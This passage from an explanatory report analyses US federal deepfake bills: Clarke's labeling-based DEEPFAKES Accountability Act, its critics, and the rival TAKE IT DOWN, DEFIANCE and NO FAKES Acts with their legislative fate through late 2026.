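Suppose someone posts a realistic sexual video of a nurse in Ohio from an anonymous account, without a label. She can report it to the coordinator at her local US Attorney's office. If investigators identify the maker, he faces the civil penalty, and also prison if prosecutors prove he knowingly broke the labeling rules and meant to humiliate or harass her. She can sue him for $150,000 if she proves the same intent. If nobody identifies him, she can bring an in rem action and show the court's order to her employer. The bill does not require any website to take the video down.

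If the maker had added all the required labels and origin data, he would owe no civil penalty and would not have committed a labeling offense, even though the video is just as explicit. The nurse could not use the bill to sue him or bring an in rem action. If a stranger then cropped out the text and reposted the video, she could sue the stranger but still not the maker.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, discussed the bill in *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024), a brief on bills before Congress. It thought the criminal penalties might increase compliance and reflected the range of harms from deepfakes. Its first criticism was that they punished only the failure to disclose, so people could still produce and share harmful deepfakes. Kocsis had noticed the same problem in the 2019 bill. The institute also thought the exception for government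 officials could become a wide loophole, and it objected that producers would not have to name the AI model they used, which would make it difficult to find the company behind the model.

The institute's proposed amendment dealt only with the last point. It would require labels to give the time of creation and, where applicable, the name, version and developer of the AI system. In an audio recording, a voice would have to read all of this out at the start. Putting these details in the origin data would make more sense, but the bill would then have to require origin data for audio.

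The institute's first criticism is right about the labeling section but not about the whole bill, because the identity-fraud offenses can apply to a labeled fake. The bill also states that the labeling section does not authorize a labeled fake that another law prohibits, and it preserves stricter federal, state and local laws and any additional remedies they offer.

These clauses help only where another law exists. Rosen describes a 2023 case in which a New York man turned the social media photos of eleven women from his high school into sexual images. He posted them with the women's names, phone numbers and addresses and encouraged others to threaten them. New York had no law against sexual deepfakes at the time, and he received six months in jail only because one image showed a minor. Clarke's bill could have exposed him to five years in prison if he had left out the labels, but it would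 not have added to his punishment if he had included them.

The people depicted could also still bring ordinary civil claims, but a label can weaken them. Kocsis explains that a defamation claim fails if the maker shows nobody could take the fake for real. He thinks a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress might succeed over deepfake pornography, though such claims are generally even harder to prove than defamation.

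A label does little to reduce the harm from a sexual deepfake. Franks pointed out that the names of many deepfake pornography sites make clear that the videos are fake, yet the people depicted still report feeling exposed and humiliated. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), damage to reputations and relationships can persist after viewers learn that an image is fake, because they often retain their first emotional reaction.

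Franks favored prison terms because they could deter people. In a 2017 survey by her group, 60% of those who admitted to sharing sexual images without consent said that harsh criminal penalties would have stopped them. Such answers are only a rough guide to behavior. Even if they are accurate, Clarke's penalties might only persuade people to label their fakes. Franks wanted Congress to state that a disclaimer does not protect anyone who distributes a sexual fake. The DEFIANCE Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2024, took that approach.

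## Rival bills in Congress and the fate of Clarke's

H.R. 5586 made no progress after the day Clarke introduced it. According to U.S. Congress records, the House referred it that day to the Judiciary, Energy and Commerce, and Homeland Security committees, and it also went to two Homeland Security subcommittees. The bill expired with the 118th Congress on January 3, 2025, without a recorded vote.

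Clarke had also lost most of her backers. The 2019 bill attracted 28 cosponsors and the 2021 bill started with 23, but in 2023 she had only Ivey. All were Democrats. The 2019 bill never got out of subcommittee either, although its cosponsors in U.S. Congress records included James Clyburn, then the majority whip, and Bennie Thompson, who chaired one of the three committees that received it.

Clarke does not appear to have introduced the bill again. The Congressional Record index on GovInfo, the government's document service, lists five bills and one resolution that she introduced between January and late May 2026. Their subjects include a statue of Shirley Chisholm, emergency braking in cars and maternal mental health, but not deepfakes. She addressed political fakes again that October with the REAL Political Advertisements Act.

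Clarke had tried to win wider support in January 2024, when AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on social media. She posted that women had been targets of deepfakes for years and that AI was making them easier and cheaper to produce. She called deepfakes an issue that "both sides of the aisle & even Swifties" should be able to solve together, as reported in The Hill's *Democratic lawmaker says AI deepfakes a bipartisan issue amid Taylor Swift incident*. Both parties later supported other deepfake bills instead.

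Those bills differ from Clarke's, and from one another, mainly in what makes a fake unlawful:

| What makes a fake unlawful | Bill | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a missing label | DEEPFAKES Accountability Act | Expired in committee |
| A missing label | AI Labeling Act, AI Disclosure Act, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Not law |
| A missing label on a political advertisement | REAL Political Advertisements Act | Reintroduced October 2026 |
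| Sexual content without consent | Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act | Not law |
| Sexual content without consent | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law since May 2025 |
| Sexual content without consent | DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate; no House vote |
| Use of a voice or likeness without permission | NO FAKES Act | Passed a Senate committee; blocked on the floor |

### Other labeling bills

Three other labeling bills appeared within about a year of Clarke's. The AI Disclosure Act, by Ritchie Torres (D-NY), would have required a fixed disclaimer on all generative AI output. The AI Labeling Act, by Senators Brian Schatz (D-HI) and John Kennedy (R-LA), would have made developers build a clear notice into AI-generated images, sound and video. The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, by Anna Eshoo (D-CA) and Neal Dunn (R-FL), called for technical standards for watermarks and provenance data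 and would have required AI developers and platforms to use them.

All three bills would require labels on content made with AI, regardless of what it shows. They would therefore have covered the fake image of a Pentagon explosion, assuming it was made with AI, while Clarke's bill would not have. They would also have required labels on many harmless pictures and missed the slowed-down Pelosi video, which needed only ordinary editing software. Clarke's own REAL Political Advertisements Act avoids most of these problems because it covers only political advertising.

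### TAKE IT DOWN: removal on request

Congress has made more progress on sexual deepfakes. In May 2023, four months before Clarke's bill, her New York colleague Joseph Morelle proposed the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which would have made it illegal to share deepfake pornography. The Hill noted that Fran Drescher, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, praised it. Morelle's bill did not become law, but a Senate bill with a similar purpose did.

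That bill was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, from Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of.

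A year later, on May 19, 2026, the FTC began enforcing the removal rule and opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a removal request or offer no way to make one (FTC, 2026). The agency had already sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit. A platform that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the platforms covered by TAKE IT DOWN as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content. Clarke's bill defined platforms similarly, so the yarn shop with a customer photo page could fall under either. But TAKE IT DOWN requires less of the shop, which must have a way to receive complaints and act on valid ones but doesn't need a detection system.

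The day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It faulted the companies for giving victims no way to request the removal of images from their sites. This approach is indirect, because a company could apparently satisfy that part of the law by adding a request form and honoring it while continuing to sell the tool.

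The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the law so far. In September, its notice *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged complaints from people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours.

EFF, which had attacked Clarke's 2019 bill, also opposed this one, warning that people could use false complaints to get lawful material removed. A platform has two days to judge a request and a financial reason to grant it, and the law gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the removal. Trump added to this concern in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The law does require people requesting removal to state in good faith that they did not consent to publication, which should deter some abuse.

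### DEFIANCE: a right to sue over labeled fakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act can get an image removed, but it does not give the victim a right to damages. The DEFIANCE Act would add that right by expanding a 2022 law that lets people sue over the disclosure of real intimate images. The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026.

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* covers intimate images that falsely represent an identifiable person and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. It explicitly applies regardless of what a label or the image's setting indicates about its authenticity, which Clarke's definition did not specify. DEFIANCE also goes further by granting a right to sue that doesn't depend on a labeling violation. The bill's findings state that labels do not reduce the harm.

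DEFIANCE also reaches more people than Clarke's right to sue. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly:

- made a fake, or possessed one, with intent to disclose it;
- disclosed it;
- solicited and received it;
- made it while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that this would probably harm the person shown.

In each case the defendant must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the person did not consent. The plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone meant to humiliate her. Someone who sells fakes of actresses purely for money might therefore escape Clarke's sexual offense, but lack of intent to humiliate would be no defense here. Customers who commissioned the fakes could also be liable.

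A successful plaintiff could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. The defendant would also pay her reasonable legal fees, which Clarke's bill did not provide for. The judge could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the images. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever was later.

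The two bills are closer on privacy. DEFIANCE lets judges allow a pseudonym, seal documents and control how the two sides handle the images during discovery, whereas Clarke's bill made sealing mandatory in some cases.

Under DEFIANCE, the nurse in Ohio could sue the man who made the video, even if he had labeled it, and anyone who knowingly passed it on. She would still need to identify at least one of them. According to the bill's findings, victims often can't discover who made a fake, but the bill has nothing like Clarke's in rem action for such cases.

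The House has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. The celebrity and businesswoman Paris Hilton went to the Capitol on November 17, 2026 to press for a vote, ten months after an earlier appearance there. She said more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her existed online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks legislators' positions, lists the bill as held at the House desk, meaning the House has not sent it to a committee.

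### NO FAKES: a property right in voice and likeness

The NO FAKES Act takes the broadest approach of the three. It would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness. They could license this right to others, and it would pass to their families after death. A realistic digital copy would be unlawful without the person's permission, even if its content were not sexual or damaging.

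Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, lead the NO FAKES Act. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts the May 20, 2026 version as the fourth in about three years, including a discussion draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that it had 15 cosponsors, eight of them Republicans.

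The bill would prohibit distributing unauthorized copies and offering products designed mainly to make them. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove the copies could owe up to $750,000 per unauthorized work. The bill would exempt parody, news and documentaries, among other uses. The committee added an amendment limiting liability when a deepfake resembles an ordinary person by coincidence.

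Several senators who let the bill through still worried about its effect on free speech. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, thought the draft could discourage lawful expression. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said it had improved substantially but its requirements still needed to fit different kinds of businesses, such as music streaming services and video game developers. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argued that the penalties would lead platforms to remove too much.

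The sponsors' main answer is a procedure for contesting removals, which earlier drafts lacked. Manatt explains that a person whose post has been removed could send the platform a counter-notice stating why the material is lawful, for example because an exemption covers it. The platform could then restore the post after at least 14 days, but would have to remove it again if the person depicted sued.

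This counter-notice process improves on TAKE IT DOWN, which has none, but it is burdensome for someone who has made a joke. The poster must sign the counter-notice in front of a notary and supply an address, telephone number and email address. Knowingly misrepresenting the material could cost $25,000 or more. A satirical video about a candidate that was removed ten days before an election could not be restored in time. NetChoice's objection still applies, because a platform risks a large penalty for leaving a fake up but can decline to restore a lawful post.

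The sponsors say they have struck the right balance. Coons said the new draft strengthened protections without compromising free speech, in a release from the office of Rep. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat who leads the House version with María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican. Blackburn has defended it as a tool against scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Many voice clones fit that description, but the disputed cases involve satire and politics.

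Concerns about those cases stopped the bill in the Senate. On September 30, 2026, Blackburn asked for unanimous consent to pass it, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on a Politico report, he questioned whether the bill could apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that Trump shares. Coons replied that the bill had already been through hearings, technical review and committee votes, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

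The disagreement is partly about strategy. Blackburn had been negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine NO FAKES and children's online safety rules with limits on state AI laws. Raw Story reported that Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package could not realistically pass the Senate. Cruz also told Blackburn he was willing to work with her, so his objection may not be final.

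### Why other bills got further

No one on the three House committees seems to have explained publicly why the committees did not act on Clarke's bill, so the reasons below are inferences from how the other bills fared.

Party politics probably mattered in 2023, when Republicans controlled the House and Clarke had no Republican cosponsor. But Democrats controlled the House in 2019 and 2021, when she had far more support within her party, and the bill still failed. The AI Labeling Act and the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act had bipartisan sponsors, but those labeling bills did not pass either.

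The scope of Clarke's bill looks like a more lasting problem. The bill ranged from criminal law to Homeland Security research, so three committees had jurisdiction over it. Each part gave somebody a reason to object or ask for more time. DEFIANCE, by contrast, amends a single section of existing law. NO FAKES covers many situations, but it starts from one easily explained idea, that people own their voices and faces.

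Free-speech concerns explain the failure of Clarke's bill less well than they first appear to. NO FAKES restricts speech more than Clarke's bill in one important respect, because a campaign that clones a rival's voice could not make the recording lawful by labeling it. Cruz's objection shows that such concerns can stop a bill, but NO FAKES had already cleared a committee by then, while Clarke's bill never got far enough for senators to debate them.

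The successful bills also had public advocates. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for TAKE IT DOWN, as did First Lady Melania Trump. The girls' stories made the harm easy to understand, and removing the images was an obvious response. Clarke's bill focused less on such victims and mainly required deepfakes to carry a label. Even after the Swift images, it was hard to present a label as what a victim needed.

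Industry support helped NO FAKES in particular. TikTok, YouTube and the recording industry's trade group backed it, and Roll Call reported that SAG-AFTRA had gathered more than 16,000 signatures in its favor. These supporters stand to gain from the bill, which would give performers and record companies a right they can license and protect platforms from liability if they remove unauthorized copies. Clarke's bill would have made platforms pay to build detection systems without giving them any comparable protection.

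Narrow scope, support in both parties and a famous advocate do not guarantee passage. DEFIANCE has all three but has waited almost eleven months for a House vote. Both DEFIANCE and NO FAKES will expire on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them first.
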